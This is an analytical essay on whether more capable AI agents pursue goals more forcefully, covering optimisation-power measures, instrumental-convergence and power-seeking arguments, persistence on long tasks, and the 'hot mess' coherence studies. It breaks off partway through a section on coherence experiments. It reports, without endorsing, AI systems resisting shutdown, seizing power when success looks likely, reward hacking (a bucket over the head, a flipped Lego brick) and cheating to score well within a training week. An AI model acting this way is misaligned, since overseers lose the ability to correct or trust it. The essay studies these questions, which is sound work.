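# Whether more capable agents pursue their goals more forcefully, and what limits how far agents go for a goal

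## What it means to pursue a goal forcefully

How hard an agent pursues a goal is different from how good it is at reaching goals. Suppose a grandmaster playing a friend over dinner plays the first decent move she sees, while a beginner in a village tournament spends all the time on his clock checking for blunders. The beginner is trying much harder, though the grandmaster would probably beat him.

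An agent's skill at reaching goals isn't enough to establish how hard it will pursue them, just as you can't tell from a chess grandmaster's rating how hard she is playing in a particular game. Yet people often argue, roughly, that an advanced artificial intelligence (AI) system will pursue its goals very hard because it is very good at reaching them. They expect it to keep going when people try to stop it, gather money and computing power, and push through whatever stands in its way. They may be right. Strong chess players mostly became strong by trying hard, and there are better arguments for the link than an inference from skill alone. But "pursuing a goal hard" covers several kinds of behaviour that need not occur together.

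### The basic terms

An agent is anything that chooses actions, such as a person, a company or an AI system. Its goal is the standard by which it ranks outcomes. A chess player, for example, ranks a win above a draw and a draw above a loss. A goal can be small (getting home by six) or enormous. The ranking alone doesn't determine how much effort the agent will put into achieving the goal.

Capability is how well an agent could reach a range of goals if it tried fully. This is close to Legg and Hutter's definition of intelligence, which Muehlhauser and Salamon (2012) quote as "an agent's ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments". People who test AI systems often prefer a measure they can observe directly. For example, *Steerability of Instrumental-Convergence Tendencies in LLMs* (2026) treats capability as what a system can do under a stated evaluation protocol, partly to avoid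 assumptions that the word "intelligence" carries over from biology. That is sensible, but a test score will understate a system's capability if the system doesn't try fully on the test.

A maximiser is an agent that always takes the option it expects to score highest by its goal (a satisficer, by contrast, accepts the first option that is good enough). Maximisers need not be clever. The beginner in the tournament may well be one, since he always plays the move he expects to be best, though he is often wrong.

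An instrumental goal is something an agent wants because it helps to reach something else, such as money, information or continued operation. Arghal, Chen and colleagues (2026) tested a simple case in *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents*. A language model, OpenAI's GPT-OSS-20B, had to cross a grid to a goal square, with a locked door in the way. The key was useful only for opening the door, and the model fetched it in every run. When the researchers removed the door but left the key, the model still picked it up in 17% of runs. If the key had been a purely instrumental goal, the model would have stopped pursuing it once the door was gone. Apparently an object that usually serves some goal can attract an agent even when it serves none, which is a reason to be careful about assuming that an AI system has a strategy whenever it acquires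 something useful.

A constraint is a rule or concern that rules out some means to a goal, however effective they are. The idea owes much to the philosopher Robert Nozick, who understood rights as "moral side constraints upon what we may do" (quoted in the Fraser Institute's *Theory of Rights*, 2022). Course notes from Pomona College explain how constraints differ from goals with the example of a sheriff who could do more good overall by violating an innocent person's rights. If respect for rights were one of the sheriff's goals, to be maximized, he might sacrifice this person to prevent worse violations elsewhere. A side constraint rules out that option before he compares outcomes. *Evaluating the Goal-Directedness of Large Language Models* (Everitt, Gârbacea and colleagues, 2025) gives a more everyday example, that it is good to make money, but not by fraud.

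### Four things that "forceful" can mean

Forcefulness here covers goal-directedness, persistence, ambition and readiness to override constraints. Many people are high on one of these and low on the rest.

Goal-directedness is the share of its available capability that an agent uses towards a given goal. A commuter might do the crossword with total concentration for twenty minutes, never look up an answer, and stop when she reaches her station with four clues unsolved. She is highly goal-directed because she uses all the capability she has, even though she gives up easily, wants very little and breaks no rules.

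Persistence means continuing towards a goal after setbacks or when returns are falling. Everitt and colleagues describe two psychological tests for it. In one, subjects must complete larger and larger tasks to earn a reward that stays the same size. In the other, they try to make words out of sets of letters, some of which make no word at all. Both tests score how long the person keeps going. Everitt and colleagues take such scores as a sign of goal-directedness. For people that may often be fair, but someone can be persistent without being very goal-directed, or the reverse. A man who has practised the guitar for ten years, ten minutes at a time with the television on, is persistent but uses little of his ability. Someone who applies her full ability to an impossible anagram may see that it is hopeless and stop. Everitt and colleagues also point out that a language model can fall into a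 loop and repeat the same output, and a test that counts attempts would score this the same as determination.

An agent's ambition is how much of the world its goal concerns, and how far into the future. A very ambitious agent may still do almost nothing about its goal. For example, a retired teacher might want to end all war permanently, but write only one letter a year to the newspaper about it and drop the subject when the editor doesn't print it.

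An agent can readily override constraints even when it has little drive to reach its goal. For example, a driver might park across a wheelchair ramp because it is the spot nearest the bakery. He doesn't care much about the bread, and if the bakery is shut he'll go home. A lot of petty rule-breaking is like this.

The worry about advanced AI depends on several of these components occurring together. An agent with a vast goal, great stamina and full use of its abilities is much less worrying if it won't lie, steal or resist being switched off. Each component therefore has to be tested separately. If more capable models turned out to retry failed tasks more often, that would show they were more persistent, but someone would still have to check whether they cheat more.

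### Optimisation power: how unlikely the result was

The best-known attempt to put a number on goal pursuit looks only at results. In *Measuring Optimization Power* (2008), Eliezer Yudkowsky, one of the earliest writers on the dangers of advanced AI, proposed asking how small a target the agent hit. The method needs two ingredients: the agent's ranking of outcomes, and a way of counting the outcomes that were possible. Count those that are at least as good, by the agent's ranking, as the one it brought about, divide by the total, and take minus the base-2 logarithm of that share:

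$$\text{optimisation power} = -\log_2\left(\frac{\text{outcomes at least as good as the one reached}}{\text{all possible outcomes}}\right)$$

The answer is in bits, and each extra bit halves the share of outcomes at least as good as the one the agent got. Suppose there are 1,024 equally likely outcomes. If the agent gets the best one, the share is 1 in 1,024, which takes ten halvings to reach, so the agent scores 10 bits. The second best outcome gives a share of 2 in 1,024, or 9 bits. The worst scores 0, since every outcome is at least that good. The scale is logarithmic because the shares get extremely small. Yudkowsky remarks that one would have to shuffle the letters of a book far more than a trillion times to get a play as good as Shakespeare's.

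When outcomes are not equally likely, *Towards Measures of Optimisation* (2023) replaces the count with the probability of an outcome at least this good if the agent had not acted. Two bits then means that this probability was one in four.

This is an elegant way to describe how far an agent has pushed the world from where it would otherwise have gone, and it is still in use. But it has two defects as a measure of forcefulness.

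The number of bits depends on which outcomes are counted. A chess player who finds the single best move among 32 legal ones scores 5 bits. If we count only the four that a competent player would consider, the same move scores 2 bits. Yudkowsky notes a similar effect when people give little credit for solutions that seem obvious to them, because they are counting from a baseline that already includes a good deal of intelligence. He also concedes that nobody will be able to calculate the exact number for most real problems.

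The other defect is more serious for present purposes. The number runs ability, effort and luck of circumstance together. If the dining grandmaster and the sweating beginner each reach a position that only one random game in 1,024 would match, each of them scores 10 bits, and the difference between them has vanished. Commenters on the two posts found sharper cases:

- Someone has two buttons. Pressing one brings about the best world he can imagine, and pressing the other gets him a taco. The effort is one push of a finger either way, and the scores are vastly different.
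- A fool who happens to know the password to an enormous abandoned bank account has more optimisation power than Einstein.
- An AI wants only that a certain coin should not come up heads on its next toss. It vaporises the coin, then builds a shell of machinery around a star to power an endless check that the coin is really gone. It scores slightly less than 1 bit, because the coin had about an even chance of not landing heads anyway.

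The coin case, from a comment under *Measuring Optimization Power*, is the most damaging to the measure. The goal looks harmless, but the case includes almost everything people fear in a forceful agent, and the measure captures almost none of it.

Yudkowsky did not offer the number as a measure of effort or of intelligence, which he defines in the same post as efficient optimisation across many domains. One commenter, who admitted to having thought sloppily about "power vs effort for years", proposed using "power" for what an observer sees happen to the world and "effort" for what the search required of the searcher. Attempts to build a better measure in bits have not gone well. *Optimisation Measures*, a sequel to *Towards Measures of Optimisation*, reports evidence against the idea that a theory of optimisation similar to information theory is worth pursuing.

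Formal work on AI risk still often uses a single parameter for both how powerful an agent is and how forcefully it pursues its goal. *Fragility of Value under Imperfect Alignment* (2026), for example, uses a number k for an agent's "optimizing power" and has k increase as the agent becomes more powerful. At k = 0 the agent leaves the world as it was. As k grows, probability concentrates on the states the agent values most, and in the limit the expected value approaches the highest that any state offers. This is a legitimate simplification for studying what extreme optimisation would do to human values, but it makes it true by definition that a more powerful agent goes further for its goal.

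### Goal-directedness: how much of its ability the agent used

Testing whether more capable agents try harder requires a measure of effort that excludes capability, which earlier definitions often included. *Evaluating the Goal-Directedness of Language Models* (Arike, Donoway and Hobbhahn, 2024) counted both the intention to fulfil a goal and competence at fulfilling it, and gave competence more weight because an incompetent agent with bad goals does less harm. That is reasonable for judging danger but circular for this question, since a more competent agent scores higher even if it tries no harder. Arghal and colleagues describe the same problem in interpreting failure. An agent that keeps failing may be unable to do the task, in which case its failure isn't evidence that it lacks the goal.

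Everitt and colleagues get round this by comparing an agent with itself at full stretch:

$$\text{goal-directedness} = \frac{\text{actual performance} - \text{random performance}}{\text{performance at full use of capability} - \text{random performance}}$$

Random performance is the average score of an agent that picks its actions by chance. If that average is 0, an agent that could reach 100 but reaches 50 has a goal-directedness of 0.5, while an agent that could reach only 50 and does so has a goal-directedness of 1. They performed equally well, but the second tried twice as hard, in the sense that it used all of its ability and the first used half. The first agent corresponds to the grandmaster in the earlier example, and the second to the beginner. A goal-directedness below 0 means that the agent did worse than chance, and one above 1 means that the estimate of its ability was too low.

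The denominator is hard to measure because nobody can directly observe an agent using its full capability. Everitt and colleagues estimate it from how well a model does on parts of the task taken separately, which assumes that a model holds back less on short pieces than on long ones. If it holds back on the pieces too, the score comes out too high. Suppose an agent could reach 100 on a task but reaches only 50, and the separate tests put its ability at 60. Its score will be 0.83 (50/60) when the true figure is 0.5 (50/100). The formula also covers only the goal the experimenters set, so a model trained to keep its answers short may fall short on a laborious task because it is pursuing brevity.

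When an agent is constrained, we also have to decide which options to measure it against. Suppose an agent could make 100 by fraud and 80 honestly, and makes 80. Its goal-directedness is 0.8 if we count everything it could have done, and 1 if we count only what it could have done by permitted means. Everitt and colleagues lean towards the first measure, since they say that many ethical principles rely on partial goal-directedness. The second separates unwillingness to break rules from lack of effort, which is preferable when the aim is to find out which of the two changes with capability. The choice matters in practice. When Arike and colleagues had models run a simulated business, GPT-4o generally earned more than the older GPT-3.5 Turbo, but did poorly where the most profitable choices were illegal or went against company values. They suspect this was because of its training to avoid harm,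 which would look like a lack of drive if only profit were scored.

Defined this way, goal-directedness does not automatically rise with capability. If an agent's ability doubles from 100 to 200 and its performance rises from 50 to 75, it achieves more than before, but its goal-directedness falls from 0.5 to 0.375. Researchers have to measure real agents to find out whether goal-directedness, persistence, ambition or readiness to override constraints rises with capability. Another question is what limits an agent when it does less than it could for a goal, and whether that limit weakens as the agent becomes more capable.

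## Why greater capability is expected to bring more forceful pursuit

People who expect more capable agents to pursue their goals more forcefully rely mainly on three arguments. The first is that money, information and staying alive help with almost any goal. The second is based on what it takes to finish a long task when things keep going wrong, and the third on how developers and customers decide which AI systems to keep. These arguments often appear together, but they support different components of forcefulness, and someone could reasonably accept one and reject the others.

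### Things that help with almost any goal

More money would help both a person who wants to cure malaria and a person who wants to open a chain of karaoke bars, and neither will get much further if they die tomorrow. Instrumental convergence is the idea that some goals are useful as means to a very wide range of final goals, which are the things an agent wants for their own sake. Tarsney (2025), in *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?*, identifies Stephen Omohundro (2008) and Nick Bostrom (2012) as the idea's most prominent advocates. They and others have suggested that most agents have reason to seek resources and information, to survive, and to protect their present goals. For example, an agent that wants as many paperclips as possible should expect fewer paperclips if someone changes what it wants.

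The argument from here to forcefulness goes roughly like this:

1. Resources, information and survival would help an agent with most of the goals it might have.
2. A more capable agent is better at seeing how they would help, and better at getting them.
3. An agent does whatever it expects to serve its goal best.
4. So more capable agents, whatever their goals, will mostly gather more resources and do more to stay in operation.

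Premise 1 looks obviously true, and Tarsney gives a precise sense in which it is. He describes an agent's position by the lotteries open to it, where a lottery assigns probabilities to the possible outcomes. A woman whose train ticket is valid only today can travel today or stay at home. If the ticket is valid all week, she can still do either, and she can also travel later in the week. She then has more power in Tarsney's simplest sense, because she has all her old lotteries and some new ones.

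Tarsney then supposes that we know nothing about what the agent wants. He draws its preferences at random, without favouring any outcome, and assumes that it maximises expected utility (the average value of the outcomes to the agent, weighted by their probabilities). Such an agent is more likely than not to choose the wider set of lotteries, because that set still contains everything it liked in the narrower one and sometimes offers something better. If the wider set extends the narrower one in every direction, as extra money roughly does, the agent chooses it with probability 1 and will even accept a small enough risk to get it.

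Survival fits this pattern. A dead agent has only one lottery available, the one that results from doing nothing, and a living agent could get much the same lottery by doing nothing. Free information also fits, because an agent can always ignore what it learns.

In most real choices, though, it is less clear which option gives an agent more power. Taking a well-paid job in Oslo, for example, opens some possibilities and closes others. In a four-outcome version of a case from Tarsney, an agent chooses between two offers. The first lets it rule out any one outcome, leaving the other three equally likely. The second lets it raise the probability of any one outcome to 1/2, leaving the others at 1/6 each. An agent that only wants to avoid one outcome should take the first offer, because the second would leave a 1/6 chance of that outcome. An agent that only wants to get one outcome should take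 the second, which gives it a 1/2 chance instead of 1/3. So we need to know something about the agent's goals to predict its choice. Tarsney proves more generally that no ranking of all possible positions by power will always predict which one an agent with unknown goals is more likely to choose.

In *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, Thorstad (2026) disputes the inference that an agent will do whatever would help it reach its goals. Money would help him with many of his goals, he writes, but he wouldn't rob a bank tomorrow even if he could get away with it, because he also cares about other people, fairness and the rule of law. He thinks discussions of instrumental convergence often conflate very different claims: that money and power are useful for most goals, that most intelligent agents will pursue them, and, much more strongly, that these agents will pursue power so far that,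 if they succeed, humanity permanently loses control of its future.

One of the best-known mathematical results on this question comes from Alexander Turner and colleagues (2021). In their setup, an agent can enter either a room, where it can move among several states, or a shutdown state, which it can never leave. Each state carries a reward. Across all the ways of shuffling the rewards among the states, the room is the better choice at least as often as shutdown, because it has more states where a high reward could fall. Turner and colleagues infer that such agents would tend to avoid shutdown, and conjecture that the agents would also accumulate resources at the expense of everyone else.

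Thorstad replies that an agent acts on the values it has, so shuffled versions of those values are irrelevant. He values helping an old lady across the street at 1 and robbing her at −100. Someone could write down the reverse, but that doesn't show that he came close to having those values. If he thinks of a dozen more crimes he could commit against her, most ways of shuffling his values among the options will favour crime, but she will be in no more danger than before.

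He also shows how much the theorem depends on the way we count states. He replaces the single shutdown state with a huge network of states, called Dreamland, where the agent can only count sheep and which it can never leave. Dreamland has more states that could have a high reward than the room does, so by the same reasoning most agents would go there, and we would have an easy way to make them harmless. One could rightly object that a clever agent would see that one state of counting sheep is much like another, but then the number of states was never a good guide to what the agent would choose.

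The earlier paper *What power-seeking theorems do not show* (Thorstad, 2024) adds that the theorems leave out the designers. People want to know what AI systems will do once someone has chosen their training for a particular purpose. A theorem about arbitrary rewards shows at most that designers need to use some judgement.

These seem to be good objections to treating the theorems as forecasts, but they are weaker reasons to think that capable agents will hold back. In the 2026 paper, Thorstad bases his optimism partly on the moral understanding of language models. He asked GPT-4o whether it would give every living person tumours to speed up cancer research, and it refused for sensible moral reasons. But a model that can explain why something is wrong might still do it when it would help with a task, as people often do. In his 2024 paper, Thorstad separates moral understanding from moral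 motivation, and says that anyone who expects AI systems to lack the motivation has to argue for it. That is fair, but anyone who expects them to have the motivation has to argue for that too. Tarsney and Thorstad disagree less than one might expect, because Tarsney doesn't claim that real AI systems will have random goals.

Tarsney's model and Turner and colleagues' model both assume an agent that already chooses perfectly, so none of this shows what happens as an agent becomes more capable. Premise 2 provides the link to capability, but it implies that better planning can lead an agent to gather either more or less. A better planner will notice more uses for money and information, but will also notice when something is useless. The language model that sometimes fetched a key with no door to open would have gathered less if it had planned better.

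Capability has a clearer effect on an agent's chance of getting away with something. In a 2025 essay on when an AI system would have reason to seize power, Carlsmith considers an employee who could hack her company's payment system and disappear with about $10 million. Her choice depends on how happy she is in her job, how much she wants the money and a life on the run, how much she minds lying and stealing, and how bad getting caught would be. Carlsmith gives her a 50% chance of success. Suppose, using made-up values, that getting away with it is worth 30 points more to her than staying in her job, after accounting for how much she minds lying and stealing, and that failing is worth 100 points less. At even odds she expects to lose 35 points (0.5 × 30 − 0.5 × 100), so she stays honest. If she becomes a better hacker and her chance of success rises to 90%, while her motives stay the same,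 she expects to gain 17 points (0.9 × 30 − 0.1 × 100), so she takes the money.

This is probably the argument's most convincing link between capability and forceful behaviour. It also helps explain why instrumental convergence predicts more about some agents than others. Tarsney thinks it is most informative about agents with a good chance of absolute or near-absolute power. Absolute power is the ability to bring about any outcome with certainty. No position could be better for a maximiser, so the difficulty of comparing mixed bundles of possibilities does not arise. Near-absolute power is nearly as attractive.

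Carlsmith argues that an AI system that could take over the world very easily, and in many different ways, would have little reason to fear failure and could probably find a way that avoided whatever it most disliked doing. It would then need to see only a little more value in taking over than in its best alternative. But Tarsney says that instrumental convergence may tell us relatively little about what AI agents will do in a world like the present one, where even the most powerful people have rivals and a grab for power is risky.

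If the argument succeeds, it mainly supports one component of forcefulness, the readiness to override constraints, and only in agents that weigh constraints against what they stand to gain. The employee weighs her dislike of stealing against the money. If she treated the ban on theft as a side constraint in Nozick's sense, a limit that is never weighed against gains, she would stay honest whatever her chance of success. The argument also gives some reason to expect persistence, because an agent that wants to keep operating will try to continue when people want to stop it.

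But the argument can't establish that capable agents are highly goal-directed, because that is one of its assumptions (premise 3). It can't establish that they are ambitious either, since a system whose only goal is to book a table for Friday has little use for $10 million. And an agent that does gather resources may have good aims. Rohin Shah, who heads Google DeepMind's team for the alignment and safety of artificial general intelligence, said in a June 2026 interview with the career-advice organisation 80,000 Hours that most of these instrumental goals are a good idea whether the agent's final goals are good or bad.

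### What it takes to finish a long task

Running a building project or designing a new aircraft takes months, and nobody can foresee everything that will go wrong. This is the starting point of a different argument, which doesn't depend on the agent's having any particular attitude to money or power:

1. Long tasks in the real world involve many obstacles that nobody can foresee.
2. An agent will finish such a task reliably only if it can get past each obstacle and then turn back to the same target.
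3. So an AI system that reliably finishes long tasks will act as though it wants something.

In this argument, a system "wants" an outcome if it brings that outcome about from many starting points and despite many obstacles, whatever is going on inside it. Chess programs already want checkmate in this sense, since they steer towards it however their opponents play. People who make the argument see AI systems' weakness at long tasks and their apparent lack of desires as more or less the same fact, and they expect both to change together.

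Long tasks are demanding because the agent has to overcome every obstacle. If a task has 50 obstacles and the agent overcomes each one independently with probability *p*, it completes the task with probability *p*⁵⁰.

| Chance of overcoming each obstacle | Chance of completing the task |
|---|---|
| 0.9 | 0.5% |
| 0.99 | 61% |
| 0.999 | 95% |

An agent that can handle nine problems out of ten will almost never finish a task that requires it to overcome many obstacles, and longer tasks are harder still. With 500 obstacles, an agent that overcomes each with probability 0.999 completes only 61% of tasks, and one at 0.99 completes fewer than 1%.

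Persistence can produce the gains in the table without any increase in skill. If the agent that succeeds nine times out of ten tries again after a failure, with the same chance as before, it gets stuck only when it fails twice, which happens 1 time in 100. The second try therefore raises its chance of overcoming each obstacle to 0.99, and a third raises it to 0.999. An agent that tries up to three times completes the task 95% of the time, while an equally skilled agent that gives up after one failure completes it 0.5% of the time. This persistence takes little extra effort, because the agent usually succeeds on its first try and so needs only about 1.1 tries per obstacle on average.

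This is good evidence for premise 2, but it doesn't follow that agents become more persistent as they become more capable. Skill can produce the same gains without persistence. For example, a builder who orders the tiles in March won't find them out of stock in June, and so has no setback to overcome. A 95% completion rate doesn't show whether an agent keeps trying after it fails or seldom fails, which is one reason to measure the persistence of AI models separately. Trying again also helps much less when every attempt fails for the same reason, as when someone who can't read Norwegian rereads a Norwegian planning form.

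Even if capable agents turn out to be very persistent, they may only be persisting in an assigned task, without any lasting goal of their own. Suppose a builder is adding a kitchen extension to a house. The inspector falls ill and the drains are in the wrong place, but she works around each problem until the extension is finished. Then she sends her invoice and goes home, with no desire to keep building. Another builder might secretly want to build extensions on every house in the street, and still behave exactly as she did until the last day of the job.

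To tell these builders apart, we would have to watch what they do when the job ends or the owners cancel it. Whether an agent treats an attempt to shut it down as an obstacle depends on its target, though proponents of the argument tend to assume that any agent good at removing obstacles will do so. If the builder's target is a finished extension, owners who change their minds are in her way, but if her target is to do what the owners want, she would be doing her job badly if she carried on. Both builders would do equally well on jobs that nobody cancels, so if developers train an AI system only on tasks that nobody interrupts, its results won't show which of these targets it has.

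Proponents fear that agents will persistently pursue goals their developers didn't intend. They think training tends to leave an agent with various goals that merely went along with success in training, and they cite humans as an example. Evolution selected our ancestors for leaving descendants, but it gave them desires for things like food, warmth and admiration. These desires served reproduction well enough for a long time, but contraception now lets people satisfy them without having children. If AI systems also end up with unintended goals, persistence will make those goals more dangerous. But the fact that long tasks require persistence doesn't show that the goals will be unintended. That claim needs a separate argument, which proponents usually make more briefly.

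How far ahead an agent needs to look also matters. Carlsmith notes that people will want AI systems to do some tasks that take years, such as helping a company grow over the next five years or managing a retirement portfolio. But he sees no strong argument that AI systems that care about an unlimited future would be commercially useful, and he thinks many tasks are too short to make large-scale power-seeking worthwhile, even for a very competent agent.

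Of the components of forcefulness, this argument therefore best supports persistence, for about as long as a task lasts. It also somewhat supports goal-directedness, since an agent that doesn't use its full ability will fail at obstacles it could have overcome. It supports ambition only to the extent that the tasks people assign are ambitious.

Whether readiness to override constraints makes an agent look better depends largely on who is evaluating it. Some of the 50 obstacles will be rules. Suppose that five are, that each has a 90% chance of having a permitted way round it, and that the agent can overcome all the other obstacles. The agent finishes 59% of the time (0.9⁵) if it respects the rules, and always finishes if it ignores them. Anyone who looks only at whether the task got done will think an agent that ignores the rules is better.

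### Which agents training and markets keep

AI developers do, to a large extent, look at whether the task got done. In reinforcement learning, a common method of training AI systems, a system attempts a task many times, and the training process strengthens whatever behaviour earned a high score. Customers then choose among the finished systems, partly by their results. This suggests a third argument:

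1. Training and markets keep the agents that get results.
2. Between two equally able agents, the one that pursues its goal more forcefully gets better results.
3. Very capable agents will have gone through a great deal of this kind of selection.
4. So very capable agents will mostly be forceful.

The entry *Relevant powerful agents will be highly optimized* on Arbital, an online reference work with many pages about AI alignment, defends something close to premise 3. It gives two reasons, either of which would be enough. The practical ways of building a very capable agent all seem to involve strong and general optimisation, and an agent that became very capable some other way would probably go on to optimise itself. To avoid both, someone would have to apply a lot of computing power to algorithms that people already understand, then somehow stop the resulting agent from modifying itself or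 building other agents. That is possible, though companies don't currently build AI systems this way. One commenter on the entry was still unsure that powerful agents would mostly have gone through strong general selection, and suggested an agent with limited powers as a possible exception.

But an agent can be highly optimised without itself optimising hard, just as a racing bicycle is the product of decades of refinement but doesn't pursue anything. Premise 2 therefore needs an explanation of why selection for results would favour forcefulness and not just skill. Part of the explanation is that a scoring system that rewards finished work will reward both. The arithmetic of repeated attempts also shows that a little persistence can be a very easy way to raise a score.

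Selection can also reward behaviour that nobody wanted. Thorstad describes an agent whose reward depended on how few unwatered tomatoes it could see. It put a bucket over its head and stopped watering. Another system was supposed to stack a red Lego brick on a blue one, and its reward depended on the height of the red brick's top. It turned the red brick on end and let it fall. If a score doesn't reflect a rule, training will favour agents that break the rule whenever doing so raises their score. This is the argument's main support for the claim that agents will be ready to override constraints. Thorstad replies that these were very simple systems, and that language models are much less likely to exploit a badly worded goal because they understand what the person meant. Understanding may help, but a system can correctly interpret what its designers meant and still learn that its scores reward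 something else.

Markets are also less one-sided than premise 1 suggests, because customers select for respect for rules as well as for results, at least when they are likely to notice a violation. A customer who wants the accounts finished by Friday doesn't want an assistant that breaks into the bank's computers to get the figures, and an AI system that did this would probably lose its maker many contracts.

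The blogger nostalgebraist raised a more basic objection in *Why assume AGIs will optimize for fixed goals* (2022), asking why a very capable AI system would have one final goal at all. (AGI stands for artificial general intelligence, a system with abilities about as broad as a human's.) People who worry about advanced AI often imagine a system with two layers. The inner layer consists of many skills, such as playing chess or working out what someone is thinking, each with its own narrow goal. The outer layer, which nostalgebraist calls a wrapper, has one fixed final goal and controls when each skill is used. But the skills are what make the system capable, and a desire for paperclips, for example, doesn't help it learn to win at chess, so it is unclear why selection for capability would produce the wrapper.

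Greater capability may not give an agent a single fixed goal. Humans became far more capable than other apes, yet their goals still change over a lifetime, often with their approval. People lose their religion, stop eating meat because they have come to care about animals, or fall in love with mathematics after decades of indifference. They can reason very well about how to reach a goal without having one goal that governs everything they do. A commenter on *Why assume AGIs will optimize for fixed goals* suggested that learning systems might instead have a spread of possible goals that depends heavily on the situation and shifts as the system meets new situations.

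An agent needs some way to decide which skill to use at any moment and how much of one aim to give up for another, but this doesn't have to be a fixed final goal. People choose between lunch and chess based on how hungry they are and how interesting the game is. Whether more capable agents settle such conflicts more consistently is a separate question, which researchers have tried to test.

Nostalgebraist's objection is strong against any argument from selection to great ambition, because an agent with no lasting goal has no lasting goal that concerns the whole world. It is much weaker against the other components of forcefulness. A man who takes up a new passion every five years may pursue each one ferociously, neglecting his family and cheating his business partners. Changeable goals could still make an AI system safer, because people might be able to talk it out of a bad idea. Nostalgebraist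 hopes for this, though the commenter thought it less likely if the system were much smarter than the people arguing with it.

The length of each training attempt matters too. Shah told 80,000 Hours that developers will not run reinforcement learning over attempts that last a year, but perhaps over "a week or a month at most". The interview's introduction, credited to its host, Wiblin, puts the current maximum at a week. Shah's default prediction is that a system rewarded only for what it achieves within a week will learn to get a high score by the end of the week, by cheating if necessary. He thinks taking over the world would look like a sensible strategy only for goals that reach much further ahead. He doesn't regard this argument as proof, because he knows of no reason why a system that learns to deceive people on short tasks couldn't carry the habit over to long ones. He accepts that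 this might happen but doesn't expect it by default.

Shah's argument seems right, since a system graded on a week's work is unlikely to acquire a thousand-year plan. But the argument limits how ambitious an agent's goals are, particularly how far ahead they reach. It gives no reason to expect the agent to behave gently within the week. If anything, an agent that cares only about Friday's score has less reason to worry about how people will react on Monday when they find out how it got that score.

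If the selection argument succeeds, it gives reason to expect agents to pursue goals persistently over periods about as long as their training tasks, and to be willing to break rules that the scorers don't check. It gives reason to expect ambition only if short-term aims generalise into long-term ones, or if a system acquires a long-term aim by accident. In Carlsmith's example of such an accident, developers train a system to be harmless, and it comes to understand this as reducing harm everywhere, including in the distant future. It would then have an extremely ambitious goal, although none of its training tasks lasted more than a few days.

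Short training may also offer less protection as capability grows. Carlsmith points out that how soon an agent can benefit from power depends on how quickly it can get and use it. A system with ten minutes to finish a piece of code might benefit from extra computing power, but it probably doesn't have time to hack into anyone's servers. A faster and more skilful system might do that in one minute and use the servers for the other nine. A week is far too short for a human to build up a fortune and spend it on finishing a project, but it might be long enough for a very capable AI system.

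## Whether smarter agents act more consistently

An agent can't pursue a goal forcefully for long unless the goal stays roughly the same. People who worry about advanced AI tend to expect more capable systems to be more consistent, since a clever enough system should notice when its actions undo each other. In 2023 Jascha Sohl-Dickstein, a machine learning researcher, proposed the opposite. His hot mess hypothesis is that more intelligent agents tend to behave less coherently, meaning roughly that a single consistent set of goals explains their behaviour less well.

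One of his reasons was the example of humans, who are apparently the most intelligent animals on Earth, yet pay for gym memberships they never use and pick fights with people they love. His more general reason was that acting only in pursuit of one goal is a very tight restriction on a system, and a system that can do more things has more ways to break it. A thermostat can only turn the heating on or off, so it has few opportunities to work against itself. If he is right, a very capable AI system that goes wrong is more likely to cause something like an industrial accident than to carry out a plan of its own.

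### A survey of what researchers think

Sohl-Dickstein tested the hypothesis with the help of 14 people he knew, all of whom had done research in neuroscience, machine learning or both. He didn't tell them the hypothesis. Four of them each wrote a list (of AI models, non-human organisms, well-known people and institutions), for a total of 60 entries. Five people, including one of the list-writers, ranked all 60 by intelligence, and six others ranked them by coherence.

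The results matched his prediction. Among living things, organisations and AI models alike, the entries that the first group judged more intelligent were mostly the ones that the second group judged less coherent. *The Hot Mess of AI* (Hägele, Gema and colleagues, 2026), which Sohl-Dickstein co-wrote, presents the survey again alongside experiments on AI models.

The rankings are good evidence of what eleven well-informed people think, but much weaker evidence about the animals, companies and AI models they ranked. The intelligence raters mostly agreed with each other. The coherence raters often didn't, probably because they understood the question differently. Their instructions were to judge both how well one fixed goal explains an entry's behaviour and how far the entry avoids undermining itself. Someone who raises three children, runs a bakery and sings in a choir will do badly on the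 first measure, even though the three activities may not get in each other's way. A commenter on *Anthropic's "Hot Mess" paper overstates its case*, a critique of the 2026 paper posted on the forum LessWrong that February, similarly noted that a thermostat is more coherent than Google by the first measure.

Observers can also mistake behaviour they don't understand for aimless behaviour. Sohl-Dickstein suggested that crows might be as coherent as sea anemones, and look less so only because we understand fewer of their actions. The list of organisations has a different problem, because it includes only those that somebody thought of. If organisations can become well known either by being clever or by sticking to a mission, those that do neither will mostly be missing from the list. Among those that remain, the cleverer ones will then seem less coherent, even if that isn't true of organisations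 in general.

### Consistent mistakes and erratic ones

Hägele and colleagues tried to replace these impressions with a measurement. They usually gave an AI model the same question at least 30 times and looked at how its mistakes varied. Suppose one student always answers that the capital of Australia is Sydney, while another says Sydney on Monday, Melbourne on Tuesday and Canberra on Wednesday. The first student's error is all bias, which is the distance between the average answer and the right one. Much of the second student's error is variance, which is how widely the separate answers scatter around their own average. The two add up to the total:

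$$\text{error} = \text{bias}^2 + \text{variance} \qquad\qquad \text{error-incoherence} = \frac{\text{variance}}{\text{error}}$$

Error-incoherence is the share of a model's error that comes from inconsistency between attempts. At 0, the model makes the same mistake every time, and at 1, its mistakes have no consistent direction.

The arithmetic is simplest for software tests, because code either passes a test (1) or fails it (0). If a model's code passes a test in 20% of attempts, its average is 0.2, which is 0.8 short of the target, so the squared bias is 0.64. The variance is 0.2 × 0.8 = 0.16. The total error is their sum, 0.80, and error-incoherence is 0.16/0.80, or 20%. If the code passes in 90% of attempts, the squared bias is 0.01, the variance is 0.09 and error-incoherence is 90%. For a single test, then, error-incoherence equals the pass rate. For many tests together, it is roughly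 how often the model passes the test involved in a randomly chosen failure.

This is a sensible thing to want to know about a failure, because it tells us whether trying again would help. But it makes the score easy to misread when we compare models of different ability. Here is a made-up pair:

| | Squared bias | Variance | Total error | Error-incoherence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weak model | 0.30 | 0.10 | 0.40 | 25% |
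| Strong model | 0.02 | 0.06 | 0.08 | 75% |

The strong model is less erratic than the weak one, with a variance of 0.06 compared with 0.10. Its error-incoherence is still three times as high, because its consistent mistakes have fallen much more than its erratic ones.

### Longer reasoning, larger models and a toy optimiser

The experiments date from the summer of 2025 and used Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4, OpenAI's o3-mini and o4-mini, and Qwen3, a family of models in several sizes. The tasks included answering multiple-choice questions on science and general knowledge, fixing real software, and completing safety questionnaires with questions such as whether the model would mind being disconnected.

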